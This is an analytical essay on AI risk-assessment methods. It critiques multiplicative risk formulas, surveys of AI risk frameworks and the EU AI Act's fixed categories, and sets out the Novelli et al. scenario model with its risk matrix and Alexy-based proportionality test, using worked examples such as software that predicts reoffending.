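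The mathematical weakness was already known in counter-terrorism, where American agencies had ranked targets for protection by a similar product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Cox (2008) objected that this product does not adjust for correlations among its components and gives risks that do not add up. The chatbot example shows both faults, since the two groups score 26 in total when scored separately and 18 when scored together. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found the three components suitable for breaking a risk into parts, but expressed risk as a function of them rather than as their product.

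That is probably the best way to read the AI version too. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves warn against looking for one root cause of an accident, because modern systems are full of feedback loops and indirect causes. They name causes such as competitive pressure, weak safety culture and operators who have stopped responding to alarms. The formula does not include how these causes affect each other, which the second level of the 2021 climate model was meant to record.

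They also offer a longer version that divides the product by the "ability to cope", meaning the ability to recover afterwards. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, this ability might be zero, which would make the risk infinite. This reflects the permanence of extinction, but halving an infinite risk leaves it infinite, so the formula cannot show that a safety measure has helped.

For that purpose Hendrycks and Mazeika use a different measure, the number of "nines" in a system's reliability. If *p* is the probability of success, the number of nines is

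*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*),

so a system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine and a system that works 99.99 per cent of the time has four. Each extra nine cuts the chance of failure to a tenth. If the chance of an existential catastrophe were a constant 1 per cent a year, humanity could expect to wait about 100 years for it, and one more nine would extend the wait to about 1,000. This measure does register progress, though it covers only probability and leaves out exposure and vulnerability altogether.

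### Sixteen frameworks and a shire's emergency plan

People assessing AI systems in practice did not necessarily consider these factors. In *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared 16 frameworks collected in November 2022, leaving out academic proposals because they wanted frameworks in use. Government agencies had published nine of them, including a draft from the US standards institute NIST and Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Most of the others came from non-governmental organisations, and one came from Microsoft.

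None of the 16 stated which risk factors it considered, so Xia and colleagues read the questions and recommendations in each and classified them. They adapted their factors from the emergency management plan of Colac Otway, a shire in the Australian state of Victoria. A hazard is a dangerous situation, arising from an AI system or related activities, that can harm people, society or the environment. Exposure is the people, property and other things within the hazard's reach. Vulnerability consists of the characteristics of an AI system that make it susceptible to a hazard. The fourth factor, "mitigation risk", covers both the new risks that a protective measure introduces and the risk that remains once it is in place.

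This definition applies vulnerability to machines rather than people, even more explicitly than the 2022 formula did. Xia and colleagues distinguish hazards, which are sources of harm outside AI systems, from vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses inside them. Biased training data in a program that sorts job applications would then be a vulnerability, whereas an assessor following the IPCC would more naturally call it part of the hazard. An applicant's lack of other job prospects is an obvious vulnerability in the IPCC's sense, but it has no clear place in this scheme. The finding that all 16 frameworks considered vulnerability therefore does not show that they considered how easily people could be hurt.

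Fifteen of the 16 also covered hazard and exposure, but only two covered mitigation risk, and only briefly. These were the AI assurance framework of New South Wales and an impact assessment from ECP, a Dutch organisation. Xia and colleagues quote one question from each. The Australian question is whether any residual risks exist, and the Dutch one is whether the system could still cause significant or irreversible harm given the planned mitigations. Both concern the risk left after mitigation rather than damage the mitigation itself could do, for example if a filter against abusive language silenced the people it should protect. If mitigation risk means only that kind of damage, quite possibly none of the 16 covered it.

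Mitigation risk is also narrower than "response" in the 2021 climate model, where "response" includes helpful measures and inaction too. An assessor using the four factors of Xia and colleagues would have nowhere to record that a company had ignored complaints about its software.

The study also found practical gaps. Only five frameworks gave specific mitigation measures, and four gave none. Most relied on assessors' subjective answers to lists of questions, with little guidance on adapting the lists to a particular sector or organisation. Many did not account for how the questions depended on each other. The European Commission's self-assessment list was an exception because its online version could change later questions based on earlier answers. Xia and colleagues wanted frameworks to connect their questions in this way, which is different from assessing whether the risks themselves interact.

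Two researchers classified the frameworks independently and settled their differences by discussion, which makes simple misreadings less likely. But a framework could be counted as covering a factor that it only mentioned briefly, so the high counts for hazard and exposure are weak evidence of how well the frameworks covered them. The low count for mitigation risk is more informative, because even a passing mention would have raised it.

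### What later work kept

The same Australian team organised the questions in its next tool by Australia's AI ethics principles, such as fairness and accountability, rather than by the four factors. *QB4AIRA* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2023) drew its 293 questions from five established frameworks. The revised version, *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024), cut the number to 245, linked general questions for executives to more detailed ones for developers, and mapped the questions to stages of development. A company can use these labels to decide who should answer a question and when, which it could not do from knowing only that the question concerns exposure.

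The decomposition lasted longer in AI safety teaching. *Risk Decomposition*, a web page accompanying an AI safety textbook, starts from probability times severity, then divides risk into hazard level, exposure and vulnerability, with the ability to cope as a further element. In its exercise on icy roads, a driver can reduce exposure by staying at home and vulnerability by wearing a seatbelt.

Existential risk researchers also kept using hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The editors of a 2024 anthology that reprinted the paper by Liu and colleagues called its approach "now widely adopted" and pointed to other chapters that used it. The editors had reason to favour a paper they were reprinting, but the approach also appears elsewhere. *What could go wrong?*, an article on the site Existential Crunch, describes a 2023 report from the UN's disaster risk office on hazards that could escalate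 into global catastrophes when combined with corresponding vulnerabilities and exposures.

More recent work on AI has also gone back to treating vulnerability as a property of the people and institutions at risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts give their judgements over several rounds and can revise them after seeing those of the group. A panel drawn from 272 experts rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors were to 24 AI risks. They rated each actor's responsibility for the risks separately, so the results can show where those most likely to suffer from a risk are not those best placed to prevent it.

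## The 2023 proposal to rate AI systems by scenario

In 2023 a group of legal scholars and philosophers, most of them at the University of Bologna, applied the whole 2021 climate risk model to AI, including response and the three types of interaction. Their proposal addressed the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft and sorted AI systems into risk categories mainly by what people use them for. The fuller version of the proposal, *AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024), recommends rating a system in each specific situation where it is used. The same software could then fall into different risk categories in two different courts or hospitals.

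### The draft Act's four categories

The Act began as a proposal from the European Commission, which drafts EU laws for the Parliament and the member states to amend. The Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) would have banned a few practices as unacceptably risky. Nobody could have sold or used a system that harmed people by distorting their behaviour through subliminal techniques, or by exploiting the age or disability of a particular group. Public authorities could not have scored people's trustworthiness and then treated them badly in an unrelated setting. The police could have used live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack.

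High-risk systems could go on the market only under strict conditions. They fell into two groups. The first consisted of products that already needed a safety check by an outside body, such as certain machines and medical devices, and the safety components in them. The second consisted of systems for particular uses, such as filtering job applications or marking exams, which Annex III listed under eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Providers had to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, and to show that a system complied before selling it. Most breaches carried a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

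All other systems faced light rules or none. According to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*, chatbots were a limited risk and had to meet minimum transparency obligations, while spam filters were a minimal risk and fell outside the proposed rules. The usual count of four categories treats limited and minimal risk as separate. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the draft lists only three levels, the last being "low or minimal risk", and Novelli and colleagues derive the fourth from the difference in obligations.

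A system's place on the list depended on its "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider could therefore work out the category before selling the system. The people who later used the system, and those affected by it, had no influence on the category.

### The objection to deciding in advance

Novelli and colleagues argue that the draft treats AI as a product and fundamental rights as technical standards that a product either meets or fails. That approach works for the amount of lead in a toy, but rights often conflict. Police software may make a city safer and reduce its residents' privacy, and the size of each effect depends on where and how the police use it. Assigning a system's category in advance means deciding in advance which right should give way. According to Novelli and colleagues, this makes some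 rules too strict for the actual use of a system and others too lenient.

The 2021 draft classified software that sorts job applications as high-risk, whether a recruiter read every application and used the software only to put them in order or the software itself rejected tens of thousands of people a year. It could therefore overstate the risk of some systems. It could also understate the risk of others, because its list included software that rates a person's creditworthiness but not software that sets the price of their insurance, even if an insurer used it on millions of customers.

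Excessive strictness does harm beyond the money that companies spend on compliance. If a hospital gives up a useful system because the paperwork is too expensive, its patients lose a health benefit, and health is one of the values the Act is meant to protect. The draft also made such errors hard to correct, because it let the Commission add uses to the list, though only within the eight areas, but not remove uses that had become safer.

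Novelli and colleagues place the draft at level 1 of the climate model. They say that it considers the determinants of risk but neglects how the drivers within them interact, and how AI risk interacts with other risks. Saying that it considers the determinants is fairer to the draft than some of their other criticism. To add a use to the list, the European Commission would have had to consider how widely people use a system, whether they can opt out of its results, whether imbalances of power, knowledge or wealth put them in a weak position, and whether existing law already prevents the harm or offers redress. These criteria correspond fairly well to exposure, vulnerability and response.

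The draft applied its criteria to a whole class of uses at once and did not explain how they combine. Someone who is both poor and badly informed may be worse off than either criterion would indicate alone. Once a use was on the list, nobody had to apply the criteria again for a particular employer or court. This is the more persuasive part of the objection. Novelli and colleagues infer the danger of wrong ratings from the draft's structure and do not document a system that it misrated.

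General-purpose AI, such as the language models behind chatbots, is the hardest case because it has no single intended purpose. An employer who pastes job applications into a chatbot is using it for a purpose listed as high-risk, even though its maker may not have intended that use. If the purpose is unforeseeable, so are the rights at stake, and a risk category based on those rights becomes arbitrary. One amendment to the draft would have classed all such systems as high-risk, putting the same burden on a model whether people used it to write birthday greetings or to advise on asylum claims.

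Novelli and colleagues conclude that building scenarios seems to be the only way to regulate these systems in detail without treating them all alike. They are probably right about specific uses, because a regulator can describe what happens when a particular employer sorts applications with a chatbot. But the company that makes the underlying model cannot describe every situation its customers will create, so the method does little to settle what that company should have to do before releasing the model.

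### The case for a fixed list

The European Commission decided in advance partly to give companies legal certainty, which its memorandum lists among the Act's aims. Companies are more willing to invest when they know which rules apply. The Commission also wanted the same classification in every member state, so that a company could sell one product across the EU and no country would write its own rules. It argued that limiting the heavy duties to a list of high-risk uses would keep compliance costs to a minimum.

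A list also takes few staff to enforce. The Commission expected national supervision to need between 1 and 25 full-time staff per country, depending on what authorities already existed. A team of that size can check whether a product is on a list and whether its documentation is in order, but it could not investigate how every hospital, bank and employer in the country uses its software.

In 2023, the European Parliament proposed an exemption from the AI Act's list of high-risk systems. A listed system would count as high-risk only if it also posed a "significant" risk, judged by the severity, intensity, likelihood and duration of the harm and whom it might affect. Companies would assess this themselves and inform the authorities. In September, 118 organisations called for a return to the original list. AlgorithmWatch's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), which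 sets out their statement, calls for an "objective, coherent and legally certain process" and objects that a company could decide whether the law applied to it. Amnesty International's version adds that countries would interpret "high-risk" differently and that authorities would lack the resources to check companies' assessments. Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act* reported that Parliament's own legal office also criticised the exemptions. A compromise text from the Council of the European Union (2023) kept the list as the default and allowed exceptions only where a system posed no significant risk.

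Novelli and colleagues welcomed the exemption but pointed out that it came without a method, so they proposed one. They concede that tying rules to broad fields of use makes systems easier to approve and monitor, and that very detailed rules can leave companies without clear guidance. To address these concerns, they propose that the Commission specify, for each field already on the list, which drivers and outside risks an assessor must consider and the starting weight of each legal principle. National authorities would then build scenarios for particular cases, and the EU's Court of Justice would have final authority.

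The 2023 proposal answers the objection that enforcement would vary between countries by arguing that risk assessment has to respond to context and that a common procedure would limit the variation. This addresses only part of the concern. The method should produce different ratings when two courts use the same software very differently. But the company has a real grievance if two authorities look at the same court and reach different ratings, and a shared list of drivers prevents that only if the authorities also judge the drivers alike.

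They accept that the cost of scenarios could deter companies from using AI in the short term. They suggest automating parts of the assessment and starting with a few companies, perhaps those with less risky systems. In the long term, they expect savings because fewer systems would have unnecessary safeguards. That may well happen, but they don't estimate the costs or the savings.

Novelli and colleagues consider replacing the Act's way of assigning categories the least practicable use of their method, which makes the proposal more modest than it first sounds. They think it more realistic for companies to use scenarios to dispute a high-risk classification, or in the internal risk management that the draft already required. The 118 organisations' complaint applies most directly to disputed classifications. A company that rates itself has an interest in a low result, and a method that requires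 many judgements gives it many chances to reach one. Novelli and colleagues would even let companies use scenarios to dispute the classification of systems in the unacceptable category, where a wrong exemption could do the most harm.

### Four determinants for AI

The adaptation, here called the scenario model, keeps the climate model's four determinants but gives them new drivers. It also keeps the three types of interaction, in which drivers merely add up (aggregate), affect each other (compounding) or trigger others (cascading). The table shows examples from Novelli and colleagues.

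| Determinant | Drivers for AI | Aggregate | Compounding | Cascading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Opaque models, biased data, interaction with other devices, mistakes in coding or supervision | Biased data, interaction with other devices, and human mistakes | Unrepresentative data and an overfitted model | Opacity leads to unpredictable or unmanageable behaviour, or to threats to security and privacy |
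| Exposure | Goods, the environment, values and rights | Harm to the right to asylum and to asylum seekers' privacy | Harm to the environment and to health | Lost access to education, which reduces equality and democratic legitimacy |
| Vulnerability | Income, education, gender, ethnicity, health, age; a lack of control bodies, procedures or policies | A vulnerable setting with little monitoring or feedback | Ethnicity, gender, poverty and other characteristics that intersect | Missing liability rules, which create further vulnerabilities |
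| Response | Safeguards on design, development and use; rules on data quality | None given | None given | None given |

The compounding example for hazard combines an overfitted model with a shortage of data about one group. An overfitted model has learned its training examples too closely, including their chance details. If the data contain thousands of people from one group and only a dozen from another, the chance details in those dozen records determine how the model treats everyone in the second group. Each fault makes the other more harmful, so an assessor who checks them separately might find each tolerable and miss the combined risk.

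This model again treats vulnerability as a property of people and institutions, whereas several earlier frameworks had assigned it to the AI system. Novelli and colleagues find the draft Act weak on this point because it treats everyone as vulnerable simply for having rights that AI could violate, and its protections against manipulation single out groups only by age and disability. They want assessors to consider how characteristics combine, since an elderly migrant with little schooling may face difficulties that neither the elderly nor migrants face in general. They also suggest that the four types of vulnerability and exposure from the 2018 work on existential risk could refine the drivers.

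Exposure changes more when the framework is moved from climate to AI. Novelli and colleagues count mainly rights and values as exposed, instead of people and buildings, and they ask the assessor to balance the values a system endangers against those it promotes, such as safety or efficiency. By contrast, fertile soil does not reduce the exposure of a town on a floodplain. The legal test that follows the scenario weighs the same values against each other, so an assessor who subtracts benefits from exposure has to avoid subtracting them again there.

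Some of the examples fit their labels loosely. The proposal lists a lack of monitoring as simply adding to the effects of a vulnerable setting, but the interaction is probably compounding. People with little money or education are less likely to complain on their own, so a lack of monitoring is likely to matter more in that setting than elsewhere.

### Response and ancillary risk

Novelli and colleagues define a response as an existing measure that counteracts or mitigates risk. The EU's data protection law, for example, requires an impact assessment before certain kinds of data processing, and a system that has had one should pose less risk than the same system without one. This lets an assessor separate intrinsic risk from net risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. The draft's critics had a good point here, because a company gets no credit for its safeguards if the risk category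 ignores them.

In the climate model of Simpson and colleagues, a response can also raise risk, sometimes because a decision maker knowingly accepts a higher risk elsewhere to solve the problem at hand. Novelli and colleagues note that responses may raise a system's risk as well as lower it, but in all of their examples the response lowers it, and they mostly discuss the harm that responses do under another heading.

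The proposal uses the heading "ancillary risk" for risks that regulation itself creates or increases. A ban, for example, ends a system's benefits and may discourage innovation, and whatever replaces the system carries its own risks. If a hospital has to switch off a program that reads scans, patients' safety depends on how well tired radiologists read them. Novelli and colleagues argue that a regulator should justify a measure by its net effect on all the values involved, not just by the protection it was meant to provide.

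With a separate heading, a regulator cannot overlook the costs of its own rules, but the heading covers only regulation. Suppose a company adds a human reviewer to its software, and its staff then stop checking the results because they assume the reviewer will. No law required the reviewer, so the lapse in checking isn't an ancillary risk. An assessor who thinks of responses as safeguards would record the reviewer as a reduction in risk. Under the climate model, the same assessor could record the reviewer as a response that increased the risk.

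Inaction, which counts as a response in the climate model, is also hard to classify. Novelli and colleagues list missing control bodies and missing liability rules as vulnerabilities, but elsewhere they treat poor liability rules as a separate liability risk and, in another example, as a policy risk. An assessor who used all three classifications would count the same legal gap three times.

### Extrinsic risks and the skin cancer example

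Liability and policy risks belong to the model's third level, which covers extrinsic risks. These are other types of risk that interact with AI risk, such as market risk or the risk that digital infrastructure fails. Some exist independently of AI and make its effects better or worse. Others result from AI, as when it concentrates economic power or leaves a country dependent on foreign technology.

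Novelli and colleagues illustrate an aggregate interaction at this level with software that diagnoses skin cancer. Algorithmic bias causes the software to misdiagnose some patients, and outdated liability law does not deal properly with AI's role in health care. They introduce the case as one in which the effects of bad policy accumulate alongside those of AI, then write that the risks are "compounded" because unclear liability makes the misdiagnoses worse.

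The confusion comes from the definitions. In the scenario model, drivers are aggregate if they emerge independently but jointly affect the risk, and compounding if they produce a specific effect when combined. Because the first definition is mostly about where the drivers come from and the second is about what they do together, a case can meet both. This one does, since liability law and biased software have separate origins and still interact. A better test is whether removing one of the two would change how much harm the other does.

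The answer matters to a regulator with a limited budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software wrongly gives 40 patients a year the all-clear. While liability is unclear, the hospital rechecks few results and catches a quarter of these errors, so 30 patients come to harm. If the hospital knew it would have to pay for mistakes, it would catch three quarters, and 10 would come to harm. Better software would halve the errors to 20, but if the hospital still caught only a quarter of them, 15 patients would come to harm.

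| Measure | Errors | Share caught | Patients harmed | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 25% | 30 | – |
| Better software | 20 | 25% | 15 | 15 |
| Clear liability | 40 | 75% | 10 | 20 |
| Both | 20 | 75% | 5 | 25 |

The two measures together spare 25 patients. A regulator who assumes the interaction is aggregate would add the separate benefits and expect to spare 15 + 20 = 35, more than the 30 who come to harm. Once the law is clear, better software spares only 5 more patients, and it may no longer be worth its price.

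Because the risks compound, the health regulator and the justice ministry need to compare their plans for improving the software and reforming the law before spending money. If the risks were aggregate, each could act without consulting the other. A cascade would give them a reason to act at its first step, since preventing that step would prevent the rest. For instance, if an opaque model makes a system unmanageable, a rule that makes the model easier to inspect may reduce the risk more than several rules about the consequences.

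The label could also affect a company's legal duties. In the scenario model, interactions help determine how large a risk is and therefore which category applies. Two authorities that agree on all the facts about the diagnostic software could label the interaction differently, and one might then impose duties that the other would not.

### Software that predicts reoffending

The proposal's most detailed scenario concerns software used in criminal trials to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act listed tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk. By May 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation, Parliament's text prohibited tools that do this by assessing a person's characteristics, such as location or past criminal behaviour. Both versions covered a whole class of tools, regardless of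 how a particular court used one.

Novelli and colleagues name four hazard drivers: opacity, low reliability, poor or misused training data, and doubtful validity. A program is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. One trained on arrest records, for instance, partly measures where the police patrol. These drivers compound when poor data make the program overestimate the risk for one ethnic group and its opacity keeps anyone from noticing. If lawyers can see how the program reached its prediction, they may find the error and get it corrected, which reduces the harm from the same data.

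Defendants are the people most directly exposed. Legal principles are also exposed, including equality, the right to a defence and the rule that punishment should depend on guilt. These principles can conflict in unexpected ways with the values the software is supposed to serve, such as public safety and more predictable decisions. For example, a developer might try to make the program fair by restricting it to data known to be unbiased. The program would then ignore a defendant's personal history, including any effort at rehabilitation, although a judge ought to consider it.

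Defendants are more vulnerable if they are poor, have little education or belong to an ethnic minority, and these drivers reinforce one another. They also compound with the hazard, because biased predictions do more damage where discrimination already exists. Novelli and colleagues also include judges and lawyers under vulnerability, because those who do not understand the program's limits may rely on it too much, and the defendant bears the consequences.

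Possible responses include standards for data quality, checks for bias, human oversight and a ban on indicators such as the postcode, which can reveal a person's ethnic or social background. A response can add risk as well as reduce it. The postcode may also help to predict reoffending, so banning it could make the program less accurate and lead to more wrong decisions of both kinds. An assessor should then record the ban as a response for the discrimination it prevents and as an ancillary risk for the errors it adds.

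The extrinsic risks are mainly legal and economic. A person detained too long because of a wrong prediction may sue the developer or the court. The prospect of such lawsuits could discourage investment, which Novelli and colleagues count as a further harm. It is less obvious that this harm belongs in the same assessment, because lawsuits also give developers a reason to improve their products, and a criminal defendant would hardly count the danger to investors as part of the software's risk.

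Two imaginary courts buy the same program. In the first, the judge sees only a score, the training data are ten years old and come from another region, and most defendants have a lawyer who meets them on the morning of the trial. In the second, the program displays the factors behind each score, the court compares its predictions with actual outcomes for each ethnic group, and the defence has a week to dispute the data. A fixed list puts the program in the same category in both courts. The scenario model would probably rate it lower in the second, because the program is less opaque there, which makes errors easier to find, and defendants have a real opportunity to challenge them.

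The description would also help the first court decide what to change. The program shows only a score, so the court would need to display the factors behind it and give lawyers more time to read them. Either change alone would achieve little. The description does not settle the category, because two assessors could agree on every detail of the first court and still disagree about whether to allow the program there under strict conditions or forbid it.

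## Turning a scenario into a risk category: the matrix and the proportionality test of 2024

Novelli and colleagues add two steps to turn a scenario's description into a risk category. First, the assessor estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and reads a provisional category from a matrix. Then the assessor applies a legal proportionality test to check whether that category balances the values at stake, and changes the category if it doesn't.

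### From drivers to a category

In the first step, likelihood depends on the drivers of hazard and response, and severity depends on the drivers of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. With the reoffending software, biased training data make it more likely that a court wrongly detains someone, and routine checks of the data make it less likely. The severity of the harm depends on factors such as which rights the detention infringes and how poor the defendant is.

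The division does not fit every case. A judge who does not understand the program's limits counts as a vulnerability, but mainly makes a wrong decision more likely. A fast appeal counts as a response, but mainly makes the harm less severe, because the defendant goes home after a week instead of a year. An assessor who applied the division strictly would miss both effects.

The matrix has five levels of severity, which Novelli and colleagues describe only in words, and five equal bands of likelihood.

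| Severity | 0–0.20 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.80–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

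There is no rule for converting the drivers into a row and a column of the matrix. Novelli and colleagues write that the hazard becomes "heavier" as its drivers grow and become more likely to combine, but they do not say by how much. Suppose two assessors agree that the program's opacity compounds with its biased data, and that a wrongful detention would be a major harm. If one puts the likelihood at 0.35 and the other at 0.45, the first would classify the program as high-risk, which lets a court use it under strict conditions, while the second would place it in the banned category. Interactions among drivers were the main reason for borrowing the climate model, yet they affect the category only through the assessor's unaided estimate.

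The assessor also has to decide what the likelihood refers to, since the method specifies neither a period nor a unit. Say that each defendant has a 5 per cent chance of a wrongful detention, that the court tries 100 defendants a year, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrongful detention in the year is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994, or 99.4 per cent.

If the harm is serious, the same program in the same court poses a minimal risk when the assessor counts per defendant and an unacceptable risk when the assessor counts per year.

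### Rare harms in the first column

A major harm with a likelihood of up to 0.20 gets only a "limited" rating, and a serious harm in the same band gets a "minimal" one. So a company whose system had a one-in-six chance of causing a major harm would mainly have to tell people they were dealing with AI. For a serious harm, the company would face only a voluntary code of conduct.

These ratings can rank one risk above another that has a higher expected cost. Suppose a light harm costs €10,000 and each step up the severity scale multiplies the cost by ten. A light harm with a likelihood of 0.65 has an expected cost of €6,500, and the matrix rates it high-risk. A serious harm, two steps up the scale, with a likelihood of 0.15 has an expected cost of €150,000, but the matrix rates it minimal.

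Governments that plan for disasters use much finer bands for unlikely events. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK government divides likelihood into five bands, with boundaries at 0.2, 1, 5 and 25 per cent. The lowest three bands, and most of the fourth, would fit inside the first column of the 2024 matrix. The guide also states the period each likelihood covers, which is two years for malicious acts and five for everything else. It gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen a 5 to 25 per cent chance, rates its impact as catastrophic and lists it among the most significant risks to the country. If the chance were 10 per cent, the 2024 matrix would rate the same pandemic as a limited risk.

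Estimates for AI fall in the same range. In the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, if companies and governments carried on as usual. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These estimates cover whole areas of risk, and the chance that any single system causes such harm would normally be much lower. The matrix treats likelihoods of 0.19 and 0.0001 alike, so an assessor could not use it to distinguish a fairly dangerous system from a very safe one.

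According to MIT FutureTech, these experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. An assessor using the matrix has to turn such a spread into a single cell. In an invented example, the spread is 16 per cent negligible, 22 light, 32 moderate, 18 serious and 12 major. If the assessor looks up each level separately, none rates higher than "limited". But the chance of a harm that is *at least* serious is 18 + 12 = 30 per cent, and the matrix rates a serious harm at 0.30 as high-risk. Novelli and colleagues do not specify which method they intend.

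### How much of this is the fault of matrices

Novelli and colleagues present their cell ratings as open to debate. In a footnote, they acknowledge that others might rate a moderate harm with a likelihood between 0.20 and 0.40 as high-risk. Better ratings would help, but some of the problems come from the matrix format itself.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 per cent. Matrices perform worst when severe harms are rare and mild ones common, as most people would expect of harms from AI. For example, a matrix might score likelihood and severity from 0 to 1, split each axis at 0.5, and rate a risk "medium" if it is high on one axis and low on the other, and "low" if it is low on both. If the two scores always add up to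 0.75, a risk with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is medium, although the product of its scores is only 0.065. A risk with a likelihood of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 is low, with a product of 0.14. On these assumptions every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

Cox also proved that a risk matrix must give its entire first column the lowest rating if it meets three conditions. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets them out. Every risk in the top category must exceed every risk in the bottom one. A small increase in likelihood and severity must not move a risk straight from the bottom category to the top. Equal risks should get equal ratings, at least at the two extremes. The whole first column must get the lowest rating because it starts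 at a likelihood of zero and so includes points with almost no risk, however severe the harm.

By that standard, "limited" is too *high* a rating for an unlikely major harm. But the theorem assumes that severity has a fixed maximum, which is a poor assumption for catastrophes. Raising the rating of one cell would therefore not really solve the problem. The first likelihood band is too wide, and splitting it would let an assessor treat 0.15 differently from 0.0001.

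*Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommends a version of this, with logarithmic axes on which each band covers likelihoods several times greater than the last. Such axes distinguish better between risks that differ by orders of magnitude, but they are also easy to misread. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments, with 2,699 people in total, in which a matrix was not always clearer than a short text. Readers did better when the band labels grew with the values (1, 5, 25, 125, 625) than when they ran from 1 to 5.

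Cox's worst case may also be less common in practice than in theory. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested for it using 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.81, so the conditions for failure were present, but the matrix still put the real infections in the right order. However, its "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk, and the matrix produced a wrong ranking once the researchers added artificial data points that followed the same pattern. They conclude that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. That advice would be hard to follow in the scenario model, where the matrix cell sets the legal category unless the proportionality test overturns it.

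*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further and argues for replacing matrices with probability distributions. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) keeps the matrix but bases the ratings on probabilistic forecasts, which forecasters can later compare with what happened. An authority assessing a new chatbot mostly lacks the records for either approach, but it could still adopt finer bands for unlikely harms and state the period and the unit, because neither change requires data.

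### "Grossly disproportionate"

The second step starts from the principle in British safety law that employers must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the rule, explains it to its inspectors in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The definition comes from a 1949 case about a coal mine. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave a measure out only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not.

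This is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which justifies a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs. A guard rail that costs £150,000 and prevents £100,000 worth of injuries fails that analysis, but an employer may still have to install it under ALARP. How far costs may exceed benefits depends partly on the size of the risk. HSE accepts a larger excess for larger risks but offers "no simple formula". According to HSE's *ALARP SPC 9* (2025), the disproportion must always be gross, but the general guidelines do not define "gross".

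Novelli and colleagues match the ALARP ranges to the AI Act's categories. Unacceptable risks correspond to the "intolerable" range, high and limited risks to the "tolerable" range, where the employer must take every reasonably practicable measure, and minimal risks to the "broadly accepted" range. They acknowledge that the ALARP principle has an uncertain place in EU law. The European Commission took the United Kingdom to the EU's Court of Justice over it, arguing that it was incompatible with a directive on safety at work. The court dismissed the case in 2007 without settling the question.

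Adapting ALARP to the AI Act also requires a way to compare things that have no market price. An employer can compare the price of a guard rail with the cost of injuries, but a regulator who bans software that predicts reoffending may give up some public safety to protect defendants' rights. Novelli and colleagues turn to the German legal theorist Robert Alexy for a way to make this comparison.

### Alexy's test

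Alexy's proportionality test applies when a measure serves one legal principle at the expense of another. It has three parts. The measure must be *suitable*, which rules out measures that harm a principle without promoting anything. It must be *necessary*: if two measures promote the first principle about equally well, the state must choose the one that does less harm to the second. It must also be *proportionate in the narrow sense*, meaning that the more it harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other.

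A ban on software that predicts reoffending would be suitable if it protected defendants. It would be necessary only if strict conditions could not protect them equally well. It would pass the third part of the test only if the extra protection justified the loss to public safety.

*On Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003) illustrates the third part with decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The court held that making tobacco companies print health warnings interfered only slightly with their freedom to do business, while the danger to health was great, so the warnings were clearly justified. In another case, a satirical magazine had been ordered to pay 12,000 marks in damages for calling a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, for using an insulting word for a disabled person. The court considered the damages a serious interference with free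 expression. It found them disproportionate for "born Murderer", which had appeared in a series of silly jokes and did the officer moderate harm at most, but let them stand for the later insult, which was humiliating.

Alexy expresses this reasoning as a ratio, which Novelli and colleagues adapt as

W = (Ix × Wx) / (Cy × Wy).

The table gives the meaning of each symbol, along with the values they use for a ban on reoffending software.

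| Symbol | Meaning | Reoffending software |
|---|---|---|
| x | A principle that the AI system serves | Public safety |
| y | A principle that the AI system endangers | Punishment only for guilt |
| Ix | How strongly the rules of the risk category interfere with x | 16 |
| Wx | The abstract weight of x, whatever the case | 4 |
| Cy | How important it is to protect y in this scenario | 4 |
| Wy | The abstract weight of y, whatever the case | 4 |
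| W | The concrete weight of x in this scenario | 4 |

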